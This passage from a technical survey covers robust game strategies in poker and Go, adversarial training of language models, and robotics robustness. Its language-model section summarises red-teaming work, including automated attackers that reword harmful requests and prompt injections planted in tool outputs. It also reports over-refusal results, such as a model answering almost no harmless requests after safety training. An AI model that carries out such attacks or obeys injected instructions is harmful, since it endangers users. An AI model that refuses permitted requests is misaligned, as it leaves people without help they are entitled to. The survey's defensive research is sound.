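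Playing the equilibrium can be a poor way to win a tournament. According to the essay *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*, the best programs win about 80% of their matches against the other entrants. A program that plays at random would win about half, ignoring ties.

### Restricted Nash response

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) gives a general way to find such compromises. The agent starts with a model of the opponent and a number p for how much it trusts the model. In a modified game, the opponent must follow the model with probability p and may otherwise play anything. This is decided at random before each hand and hidden from the agent. The agent's equilibrium strategy in this game is called the restricted Nash response. At p = 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 a best response to the model.

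For the rock-heavy opponent, the restricted Nash responses are:

| Trust in the model, p | Agent's strategy | Gain per round if the model is right | Largest loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

When p is below 2/3, the opponent can offset its excess of rock by playing more paper and scissors on its free rounds, so the agent has nothing to exploit. The thresholds also follow from the break-even formula, with 1 − p as the probability of a hostile opponent. Moving from the first strategy to the second gains 1/6 and risks 1/3, so the break-even probability is 1/3. Moving from the second to the third gains another 1/12 and risks 2/3 more, so the break-even probability is 1/9.

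Restricted Nash responses are closely related to the ε-safe strategies that McCracken and Bowling (2004) defined in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*. A strategy is ε-safe if it can lose at most ε relative to a safe value, here the value of the game. An ε-safe best response is an ε-safe strategy that earns the most against the opponent model, but it is hard to compute directly in a large game. Johanson and colleagues prove that every restricted Nash response is an ε-safe best response, where ε is its own exploitability.

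The proof is by contradiction. On free hands, the opponent minimizes the agent's return, so the agent earns the game value v minus ε. Any other ε-safe strategy would earn at least v − ε on those hands. If it also earned more against the model, it would have a higher return in the modified game, which is impossible because the restricted Nash response is already a best response there.

The theorem does not guarantee that a designer can reach every ε by adjusting p. In rock-paper-scissors, a designer can reach a loss limit of 0.1 only at exactly p = 2/3, where many strategies tie. In poker, which has far more decisions, Johanson and colleagues obtained a range of intermediate levels. They found that giving up a little of the gain against the model greatly reduced exploitability.

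They then tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em, against seven programs and one near-equilibrium strategy. They measured winnings in millibets (thousandths of a small bet) per hand. For scale, a player who always folds loses 750. They chose p for each opponent so that the response's exploitability was about 100. The table shows four of the seven programs.

| Target program | Best response against target | Restricted response against target | Near-equilibrium against target | Best response, average over all eight | Restricted response, average over all eight |
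|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 | −129 | 43 |
| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | 93 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | 41 | −148 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 111 | 70 | 3 | 59 |

The best responses were brittle. The best response to A60 won 2,170 millibets per hand against it but lost an average of 472 per hand to the other seven players. Every other best response lost to A60, even though A60 is weak and the near-equilibrium strategy beat it easily.

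The restricted responses won much more against their targets than the near-equilibrium strategy did, but averaged about the same as its 56 across all eight players. They therefore help most when the agent can identify its opponent. In 1,000-hand matches, Johanson and colleagues let an algorithm choose among four counter-strategies according to their winnings. Choosing among restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium strategy against two unrelated competition programs, while choosing among best responses did badly.

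### Trusting the model only where there is data

*Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) found that restricted Nash responses can fail because a model built from observed hands is more reliable in some situations than in others. The test opponent was an overly aggressive program that could lose at most 28 millibets per game in the paper's simplified version of poker. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the response more exploitable and reduced its winnings. Where the model had no data, it assumed that the opponent would call, and the response exploited that guess as if it were a real weakness.

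The source of the data also mattered. Games the opponent played against itself were useless for restricted Nash responses, because they never reached many of the situations that the agent's new strategy would create. Johanson and colleagues had instead collected data by having the opponent play a simple program that never folds, which forces the opponent into more situations.

Data-biased responses replace the single p with a separate one for each situation. If the agent has seen the opponent act n times in a situation, one version uses

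p = p_max × n / (s + n)

With p_max = 1 and s = 1, p is 0 with no observations, 0.5 after one and 0.9 after nine. Where there are no data, the opponent can do anything, so the agent prepares for the worst. In the experiments, responses built from only 100 or 1,000 games won little more than the equilibrium, but they were barely more exploitable as long as p_max was below 1. Data from the opponent's games against itself also became useful.

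This formula also has a Bayesian interpretation. Johanson and Bowling prove that, with p_max = 1, the response maximises the agent's worst-case expected winnings over a set of prior beliefs about the opponent. The set contains every prior that treats situations independently and carries no more weight in any situation than s observations would. As data accumulate, the choice of prior matters less and the agent moves from the equilibrium towards a best response.

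*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* instead builds an uncertainty set of opponents that contains the real one with high probability. Suppose the agent is confident that its rock-paper-scissors opponent plays rock at least 40% of the time and scissors at most 30%. Always playing paper then earns at least 0.1 a round on average against every opponent in the set. However, an opponent that changes its strategy may leave the set.

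### Risking only what the opponent has given away

The methods above accept a possible loss in exchange for a gain. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) shows that an agent in a repeated game can sometimes exploit its opponent without lowering its own guaranteed total payoff. Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023).

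The agent keeps a running balance, k, of what the opponent's mistakes have given it, starting from zero. It may play any strategy with an exploitability of at most k. After each round, it updates the balance:

new k = old k + (expected payoff of the agent's strategy against the opponent's move) − v

Using the expected payoff removes the luck in the agent's own random choices. The balance can never become negative, because no opponent move can reduce it by more than the exploitability of the agent's strategy. Over the whole match, the agent's expected total payoff is therefore at least the game value times the number of rounds.

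In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the balance stays at zero, even against an opponent who always plays rock, because the equilibrium strategy earns exactly 0 against every move. The rule works only if the opponent makes mistakes that lose points against an equilibrium strategy. Suppose an opponent who hesitates loses half a point, whatever the agent plays. After one hesitation, the balance k is 0.5, and the agent can play rock a quarter of the time and paper three quarters. If the opponent then plays scissors, the agent's expected loss of 0.5 returns the balance to zero. If the opponent plays rock, the agent's expected gain of 0.75 raises the balance to 1.25.

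Hidden cards make the calculation harder because a bet may be a mistake with one hand and correct with another. When the opponent's cards are revealed after the round, the agent assumes the opponent would have played perfectly with every other hand. This gives a low estimate of the gift, which keeps the guarantee valid.

In one version of the method, the agent plays an equilibrium strategy until the balance covers the full exploitability of a best response, and then plays that best response. McCracken and Bowling's earlier rule also adjusted the permitted risk after each round, but added a small extra allowance each time. Under their rule, the average loss per round approaches zero in an endless match, but this guarantee doesn't apply to a finite one.

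Large games rarely have a known exact equilibrium. Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so programs use approximations. Jeary and Turrini replace the game value with the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting strategy. If that strategy can lose 0.02 a hand, the exploiting agent's worst case is also a loss of 0.02 a hand. The lower baseline also lets the balance grow whenever the opponent doesn't fully exploit the starting strategy.

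### Letting evidence set the deviation

The most detailed recent method is confidence-scheduled restricted responses (CS-RNR), introduced in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, July 2026). It combines restricted responses with a statistical test of the opponent's behaviour and a direct check on the agent's own strategy. The main test game is Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards, two betting rounds and an ante of one chip.

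The agent groups similar situations into 12 pools and counts how often the opponent takes each action in each pool. It compares each frequency with the equilibrium frequency, using confidence intervals that stay valid however often it checks them. It treats a difference as real only if the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. Under idealised sampling assumptions, the chance of any false alarm against a fixed opponent is at most 5% over the whole match.

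For example, suppose the opponent raises 60 times out of 100 in a pool where the equilibrium strategy would raise 20% of the time. The interval extends about 23 percentage points on each side, from 37% to 83%. Because it excludes 20%, the agent treats the difference as real, but it cautiously models the opponent as raising only 37% of the time, the end of the interval closest to equilibrium. With more data, the interval narrows and the model moves closer to 60%.

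If no difference is confirmed, the agent plays its equilibrium strategy. Otherwise, it searches for a level of trust, p, at six checkpoints in an 800-hand match:

1. Build an opponent model from the confirmed differences.
2. Calculate a restricted response in which the opponent follows the model with probability p at each decision.
3. Find the best response to this complete strategy in the original game, and calculate how much it would win above the opponent's game value. This amount is the certificate, B.
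4. Lower p if B exceeds the budget, which is 0.15 chips per hand. Otherwise, test up to two higher levels and keep the last one that stays within the budget.

The certificate does not depend on the opponent model. No opponent can expect to win more than its game value plus the budget B, so in a zero-sum game the agent's expected return is at least its own game value minus B, apart from a small numerical error in the reference value. This holds even if the opponent knows the agent's strategy and adapts to it. A bad model can reduce the agent's expected return, but not below this bound.

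Li and Huang tested the method on 24 scripted opponents, with ten runs each. The gains below are averages over the last fifth of each match, in chips per hand above the equilibrium value.

| Method | Gain | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model half the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
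| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| Full best response, once test hands confirm a profit | 0.034 | 11 | Not certified |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CS-RNR captured about 18% of the gain available with perfect knowledge. The half-and-half mixture earned slightly more, but its exploitability was nearly 14 times the budget. The fixed restricted response did almost as well as CS-RNR and happened to stay within the budget. In a smaller test with p fixed at 0.7, it reached 0.248. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the restricted response, while the certificate enforces the budget.

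The budget greatly reduced the agent's losses against opponents that adapted. One opponent played a best response every time the agent changed its strategy. Against it, the agent's worst expected loss was 0.063 chips per hand with the budget, and its average loss was 1.79 without it. Another opponent played badly at first and then punished the agent for exploiting it. The agent lost 0.009 chips per hand to this opponent with the budget and 1.25 without it. Across three games, Li and Huang checked 36,000 hands and found no loss that exceeded the certificate by more than the numerical tolerance of 0.005. Since the inequality follows from the definition of B, these checks mainly test the software.

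CS-RNR was slow to find weaknesses. An 800-hand match gives only 40 to 155 observations per pool, so the observed frequency has to differ from the equilibrium frequency by roughly 28 to 45 percentage points before the agent can act on it. Twelve of the opponents made small errors everywhere instead of a few large ones. With a test better suited to long matches, CS-RNR exploited 1 of these 12 after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made mistakes worth at least 1.30 chips per hand, but CS-RNR gained nothing from them in 800 hands because the relevant situation came up too rarely. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, similarly writes that opponent modelling has so far had quite limited effectiveness in imperfect-information games.

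CS-RNR's guarantee is also weaker than Ganzfried and Sandholm's. Its budget renews every hand, so the permitted expected loss over 800 hands is 120 chips, whereas their agent's expected payoff never falls below the game value. In return, CS-RNR can exploit mistakes that lose nothing against an equilibrium strategy.

*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a single budget for a whole session, which limits the total KL divergence between its play and a fixed reference strategy. Before each deviation, the agent estimates both the possible loss and the value of saving the budget for later. This let it capture 78% of valuable late opportunities in Leduc, compared with 63% when it ignored the future. Its gain against weak opponents was nearly six times its loss against the worst opponent. These losses were measured, and the method does not guarantee a limit on losses against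 every opponent.

### Where the guarantee ends

The equilibrium guarantee requires exactly two players with opposed payoffs. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) uses the game of Chicken to show that the guarantee can fail when payoffs are not opposed. Two drivers approach a single-lane bridge. If one swerves and the other goes straight, the driver who swerves loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, both get 0, and if both go straight, both lose 10.

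In one equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time and expects to lose 0.1. But against a driver who always goes straight, this strategy loses an average of 1.9. The max-min strategy is always to swerve, which never loses more than 1. In two other equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which they go straight, and if both follow their preferred one, they crash.

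Ganzfried proposes a compromise in which the opponent tries to hurt the agent with probability ε and otherwise pursues its own interests. In Chicken, the agent switches to always swerving when ε reaches 0.1. This is again the break-even probability, since swerving instead of going straight loses 1 if the other driver swerves and gains 9 if the other driver goes straight.

A third player can also break the guarantee, even if all payoffs add to zero. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If everyone tosses a fair coin, they are in equilibrium and expect to earn 0. But if two players always choose heads, the third still tosses tails half the time and loses an average of 1 a round.

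Finally, the guarantee covers only the game the designers solved. Limit hold'em has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, so Johanson and colleagues solved a simplified version that treats similar hands as identical. They warn that exploitability in the full game may differ from the figure in the simplified one. Li and Huang's exact certificate is practical only in small games, because it requires a best-response calculation over the entire game. Programs that learn without such a calculation may have serious weaknesses that ordinary opponents never find, as the defeats of strong Go programs showed.

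## Adversarial and randomised training for language-model agents

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, gives a probability for each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. This makes it a policy, and developers can train it by reinforcement learning. Its environment is the user, any retrieved documents, and the tools it can call, such as a calendar or a search engine. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes tool use as a partially observable MDP, in which the agent cannot observe the whole state, such as what the user really intends or whether each service is working. The agent observes the conversation, a list of tools and the results of its earlier calls, and its action is to call a tool with particular arguments.

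The average-case and max-min objectives have the same form for language-model agents, but each environment is now a request together with the tools and text the model encounters while handling it. Domain randomization inserts random errors into this environment. Adversarial training uses a second language model to write part of it.

### Limits on what the adversary can write

Roboticists can cap an adversary's force in newtons, but there is no comparable unit for changes to text. Changing "reads" to "deletes" in a request for a program that reads government files makes a harmless request harmful, while a complete rewording may change nothing important. A limit on the number of changed words would therefore allow some edits that alter the request's meaning and rule out some that preserve it.

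One substitute is to limit where the adversary can write. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker at OpenAI that may alter only one tool response, or a few files without special privileges. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and rejected attacks earn no reward.

Another approach is to fix the meaning of the attacker's request. The attacker receives a "seed" request and must reword it without changing its intent, and a judge, usually another language model, checks the result. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) enforce this with a bonus or penalty in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, but an attacker can ignore it. When they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the share of rewordings that kept the intent fell to about 60%.

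*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) adds a KL penalty that keeps the attacker close to an ordinary language model. With the paper's coefficient of 0.1, raising an attack's reward by 1 multiplies its relative odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. That can make a rare but readable attack common, but a string of gibberish that the original model would practically never write would still be very unlikely. KL balls have the same limitation. The trained defender's results are consistent with this limitation. On one model, a method that writes readable attacks succeeded 7% of the time, while one that searches for unreadable strings succeeded 25%.

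### Random errors in tool use

Zhou and colleagues built their benchmark from 199 single-turn tasks and 22 types of error, each based on a documented software fault or a published study. They tested 21 models.

| What the error affects | Types | Example | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 4 | Typing mistakes in the request | Under 5 points |
| Action | 6 | Two tools with the same name | 10 to 20 points |
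| Reward | 6 | A costly tool whose name suggests that it is cheap | About 40 points |
| Transition | 6 | The first tool call times out | About 30 points |

Larger models were not reliably more robust. In one model family, transition errors lowered the 8-billion-parameter version's score by 30 points and the 32-billion-parameter version's by 40.

The training recipe, ToolRL-DR, modifies an existing reinforcement learning method for tool use by replacing its roughly 4,000 clean examples with ones that contain observation, action or reward errors. Zhou and colleagues left transition errors out of training to see whether robustness to the other errors would extend to them. All three columns below use the same 3-billion-parameter model.

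| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on clean examples | Trained on randomised errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Observation errors | 59.4% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Action errors | 41.3% | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Reward errors | 16.2% | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| Transition errors (held out) | 37.1% | 32.3% | 41.2% |

Randomisation did not measurably reduce performance on clean tasks. For the types of error used in training, most of its benefit was on reward errors, and it made no difference to action errors.

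Randomised training raised accuracy on the held-out transition errors by 8.9 points compared with clean training. Zhou and colleagues attribute this gain to persistence, because the randomised agent gave up without a second tool call in about 240 of 1,194 cases, down from 380. However, clean training had reduced accuracy on these errors by 4.8 points, so more than half of the gain only reverses that loss.

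Transfer was weaker in a second test, where training on observation and action errors alone raised accuracy on reward errors from 18.8% to 23.0%. Accuracy reached 30.3% when the training data also included reward errors, so training on the tested type of error helped much more than training only on other types. All of these figures are averages over a fixed list of errors that do not adapt to the agent.

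### Attack and defence as a game

An attacker model can adapt. In Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewords a request, the defender answers, and a judge model scores the exchange. The objective is

min over attackers, max over defenders:  E[ r(prompt, response) ]

where r is −1 for an unsafe response and at least 0 for a safe one. One model plays both roles with the same weights. Half of the seed requests are harmless, and the attacker also wins if the defender refuses one of those.

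Liu and colleagues prove that, at an equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt. If some prompt led to an unsafe response, the attacker could send it every time and reduce the defender's reward to −1. But the defender could earn at least 0 by refusing everything, so the players would not be in equilibrium. The theorem does not ensure that the defender is useful, since a model that refuses everything is also safe on every prompt.

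Self-play, in which the attacker adapts during training, reduced harmful answers more than training on fixed attacks did. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, a model with 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers 74% of the time originally, 51% after training on fixed attacks, and 37% after self-play.

Paulus and colleagues object to both the shared weights and the zero-sum reward. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks on request is already unsafe as a defender. In a zero-sum game, the attacker can also win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer. Their method, AdvGame, uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. It rewards the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, but not when the defender produces gibberish.

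AdvGame reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 69.6% to 8.5%. Only part of this reduction came from the game, since the rate still fell to 16.6% with an attacker that did not learn to attack better. With a judge that scored answers one at a time instead of comparing pairs, the rate was 30.8%, so the choice of judge mattered more than training the attacker.

Work in 2026 has used both designs. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) keeps a single model and a zero-sum game, while *MAGIC* (2026) trains separate models in turn. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, add two features to MAGIC's game. The attacker earns a bonus for trying neglected strategies, and the defender keeps practising against earlier successful attacks. They compared three methods on Qwen2.5-7B:

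| | Original | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | – | Shared | Separate | Separate |
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 6.8% |
| Success of the best automated attack tried | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% | 42.8% |
| Success of attacks over several turns | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| Disguised harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 98.0% | 96.8% | 99.4% |
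| Win rate in a test of general helpfulness | 33.7% | 34.3% | 33.2% | 36.0% |

The improvement was largest on the fixed set of prompts and smallest against multi-turn attacks, which none of the three methods used in training.

### Usefulness and over-refusal

In the last two rows, safety training seems to reduce usefulness very little, but the reduction is larger for other models and methods. In the worst case that Liu and colleagues report, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 0.4% of the harmless requests in a standard test after training with a rival method called LLM-LAT, down from 92.4%.

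AdvGame's effect on how often models answered harmless requests depended on the model and the requests. On harmless WildJailbreak requests written to look harmful, Qwen's rate of answering fell from 100% to 94.4%, and Llama's fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. On XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama's rate rose from 84.4% to 88.0%.

On WildJailbreak, AdvGame raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests by 28.9 percentage points and lowered its rate of harmful answers to harmful requests by 52.2 points. By the break-even formula, if a harmful answer is as bad as a wrongful refusal, the trained model is better only when more than 36% of such requests are harmful. If a harmful answer is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 5%.

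Adversarial training can make a model worse at conversation as well as cause over-refusal. Self-play without any other training reduced the 14-billion-parameter model's win rate in a conversation test from 37% to 21%. Liu and colleagues restored it to 38% by also training the model on ordinary helpful answers, but this raised the rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 27% to 37%, reversing part of the safety gain.

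Most of these methods include harmless requests in training to keep the defender from learning to refuse everything. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), for example, rewards the defender for resisting attacks on harmful prompts and for being helpful on harmless ones.

### Attacks on agents that use tools

In prompt injection, a stranger plants instructions in web pages or email that an agent reads. Refusing the whole task is a poor defence, because the user's own request is usually legitimate.

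*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) gives the defender a reward of +1 or −1 for safety and another +1 or −1 for completing the legitimate part of the task. The attacker, a separate model, writes the request, the tool descriptions and the tools' output, and receives the negative of the defender's average reward.

A defender learns nothing from an attack that always succeeds, a problem that also arises with overly strong adversaries in robotics. AgentSafeEvo therefore gives more weight in training to tasks on which the defender's results vary.

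| Test | Original model | Fixed attacker | AgentSafeEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour, Agent-SafetyBench | 49.1% | 31.0% | 17.8% |
| Successful injections, AgentDojo | 22.2% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Tasks completed under attack, AgentDojo | 53.6% | 61.4% | 66.5% |
| Household planning tasks, no attack | 30.3% | 30.9% | 43.7% |
| Choosing and calling functions, no attack | 66.1% | 66.7% | 66.0% |

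Here, safety training improved usefulness or left it about the same, probably because the agent was also practising tool use. Training against a learning attacker gave almost no more protection from injections than training against a fixed one. The final attacker still succeeded against the final defender 49.8% of the time, down from 92.6% against the original model.

GPT-Red applies the idea at far greater scale, with about as much computation as OpenAI uses to train a production model with reinforcement learning. The attacker can test drafts on the defender before submitting one. When trained against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many, much as Vinitsky and colleagues used a population of adversaries for robots.

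OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model in July 2026. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a human-written set from a 2025 competition, apart from one grading error. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's new attacks in the same scenarios succeeded. On harder attacks and tasks held out from training, the share of attacks GPT-5.6 resisted ranged from just over 50% to 89%. GPT-5.6 also differs from its predecessors in other ways, so comparisons with them do not isolate the effect of GPT-Red. A controlled experiment on a smaller model does support the method, since defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those trained against fixed ones.

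### Better results without a guarantee

None of these methods gives the trained model a worst-case guarantee. Liu and colleagues state that their theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach one. The theorem also defines safety by the judge's score, so it does not cover the judge's mistakes. Paulus and colleagues prove that their game has a unique equilibrium if each player can set its probabilities separately for every possible text, which a neural network cannot do. Even at that equilibrium, the KL penalty leaves some probability on every response that the original model might give, including unsafe ones.

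In small poker games, Li and Huang could certify a strategy by calculating the opponent's best response. A vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 fragments, so no one can do the same for text. A measured attack success rate is therefore only a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve.

The attacker used in training can be much weaker than the best one available. In Yu and colleagues' tests, MAGIC's attacker succeeded on 3.8% of requests against its own defender, while DACE's attacker succeeded on 16.3% against the same defender. MAGIC's attacker had also become worse at attacking unfamiliar models. Its success rate averaged 14% across four of them, compared with 33% for a model with no attack training. DACE's attacker averaged 68% on those four models, but it succeeded only 5.3% of the time against its own defender, compared with 10.3% for the model with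 no attack training.

Slowing progress is also weak evidence that training has reached an equilibrium. *CHASE* (2026) reports that the change per round fell from 23 to 10 percentage points and interprets this as a sign of convergence. But over the same rounds, the attacker's successful prompts became less convincing, falling from 4.8 to 2.4 on a five-point scale, so progress may have slowed because the attacker was running out of good attacks.

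Average success rates also understate the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. In the multi-turn test of DACE, 37.5% of individual attack strategies worked, but at least one of ten strategies worked for 79.1% of the harmful goals.

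## What happens outside the modelled set

A worst-case guarantee holds only if the true environment belongs to the uncertainty set. RRLS cannot show what happens outside that set, because its main methods train on the same parameter ranges it tests. Each new kind or level of disturbance needs its own evidence, though designers often hope that robustness to some disturbances will protect against others. For example, a robot trained with motors up to 10% too weak might encounter motors 40% too weak, delayed commands, or both at once.

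### Larger disturbances

The broadest evidence comes from *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark whose main comparison covers 20 algorithms, 14 robust and 6 standard, under 220 disturbances of simulated walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm five times by its usual procedure, froze the policies, and ran 20 episodes per disturbance. They sorted the disturbances into four levels. On the walking robots, for example, the lowest level multiplies gravity, body dimensions or motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1, and the highest by 0.6 or 1.4. They scaled scores so that 0 is roughly random behaviour and 100 is a strong reference score.

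Both groups' scores fell from the lowest level to the highest, and the robust methods' lead over the standard ones shrank from 10.3 points to 5.1. This does not prove that robust training stops working, because a gap in points also shrinks when both scores fall by the same proportion. If scores of 60 and 50 drop to 30 and 25, the gap halves but the first group is still 20% ahead.

The advantage also comes partly from building on stronger standard algorithms. Three offline methods that learn a generative model of the dynamics beat the average standard method by 9.8 points, but they beat IQL, the standard algorithm they all build on, by only 2.5 points (95% interval −0.3 to 4.9). For RARL and domain randomization, which disturb the simulator during training, the corresponding margins were 9.6 and 6.6 points.

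Domain randomization is the clearest case of testing on larger disturbances of the same kind as those in training. The walking robots were trained on multipliers between 0.9 and 1.1, so most of the test settings were outside the training range. Domain randomization methods still had the best average online scores when the dynamics changed, although that average includes the mildest settings. Earlier results are mixed. QARL's four-legged robot withstood winds far stronger than those in training, but CoDRA's double pendulum usually fell once the force was just past its training limit.

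Outside the training range, a policy can also keep its return but fail in some other way. In one RobustRLlib task, a robot arm opens a drawer under 14 conditions, each of which moves one parameter beyond that range. A policy trained with domain randomization and one trained with SPiDR, a method that also limits strain on the joints, both succeeded about 99.6% of the time. But the SPiDR policy stayed within the strain limit in 84% of episodes, while the randomized policy, whose training objective did not include that limit, never did.

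### Different kinds of disturbance

RARL rests on the hypothesis that an agent robust to forces will also be robust to errors in mass and friction. Elementary mechanics gives some support. Suppose that a motor force u pushes a mass m along a level track, but the real mass is m + Δ. The acceleration a then satisfies

(m + Δ)a = u,  or equivalently  ma = u − Δa

The heavier robot therefore moves as the nominal one would with an extra force of −Δa. For an extra 1 kg and an acceleration of 5 m/s², this is a 5 N force opposing the acceleration. If the adversary can apply this force at the right place and at every moment, the heavier robot is already in the uncertainty set, so protection against the added mass is not really a transfer beyond that set.

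In practice the match is only partial, because the Hopper adversary pushes on the foot and cannot exactly reproduce the effect of a heavier torso. Pinto and colleagues observed that it did learn to imitate some friction errors by pushing the foot upward while it was on the ground, which reduces grip. When they changed mass and friction together, agents trained with RARL received higher rewards than ordinarily trained agents for most, but not all, combinations.

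The same reasoning suggests that transfer should fail when a delay has effects the adversary can't imitate. A delayed command acts like a motor disturbance equal to the old command minus the new one. If the command switches from full power forwards to full power backwards, the disturbance is twice the motor's maximum, which is more than an adversary with a modest force limit can apply.

If a policy uses only its current observation, mistaking state s for state s′ has the same effect as replacing the action π(s) with π(s′). Training a policy against false observations might therefore also help it handle corrupted actions.

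A second set of RobustRLlib tests, which applied the same 22 disturbances to the Hopper robot for online and offline methods, fits this idea. Among online methods, a version of ATLA did best under corrupted observations, which it targets, and also under corrupted actions. Domain randomization did best under changed dynamics, which it targets, and also under delays in carrying out commands. Among offline methods, the best method varied with the type of disturbance. Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's stated target does not reliably predict where it does best.

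That conclusion needs some qualification, because for dynamics and observations the best online method was one designed for the purpose. The less expected results concerned actions and delays, which are not the stated target of any method in the library. The winning version of ATLA may also owe part of its success to longer training (about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for most related methods) or to its memory of the last 100 steps.

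When disturbances differ in kind, their size does not predict how much harm they do. Chen and colleagues also tested a policy that controls two robot arms from camera images and had no special robustness training. It kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity and 33% under the strongest image blur. A brightness change altered the images about seven times as much as the blur did but barely reduced performance.

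### Several disturbances at once

Disturbances that are harmless one at a time can be harmful together. Suppose a robot can withstand an extra force of 10 N, and a heavy load and a worn motor each act like a force of 6 N. The robot passes a test of either problem alone but falls when it has both.

Chen and colleagues combined disturbances on Hopper and on Pusher, a simulated arm that pushes an object to a goal. They tested the strongest online method (the same version of ATLA) and the strongest offline method (RORL). Under the combined disturbances, both methods fell below half of their nominal scores and did worse than under any of the individual disturbances.

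It is less clear how much of this comes from combining the disturbances. On Hopper, delay alone removed about two-thirds of the score. Pusher's combination was extreme, with link masses between 0.03 and 32 times normal. The tests do show that single-disturbance results overstate robustness, since a real robot rarely faces only one disturbance.

### Opponents that self-play never produced

In games, an agent can face situations it never met in training even when the rules stay the same. Go programs such as KataGo learn mainly by playing against copies of themselves. If this training reached an equilibrium, its guarantee would cover every opponent, including those that never appeared in training.

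In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed that a superhuman Go program can still be highly exploitable. They trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, and the adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as −1, and each side plays each colour equally often, the value of the game is 0. KataGo's average against this adversary was below −0.94, so its exploitability was at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by leading it into positions that it misjudges badly. The attack also worked against other Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out.

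Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Practice positions.** KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions like those in the attack.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers trained a new adversary and then a better defender, nine times over. The defender played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
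- **A different network.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

The first two defences stopped the original adversary. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program. "Search" in the table is the number of continuations the program simulates before each move. For the December 2023 version of KataGo, 64 is enough for superhuman play.

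| Defended program | Search | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with practice positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same program, different adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with more practice positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same program, different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

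Several of these adversaries needed about 5% to 26% as much computation as the program they defeated. The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round program won 4% when that program searched 4,096 continuations.

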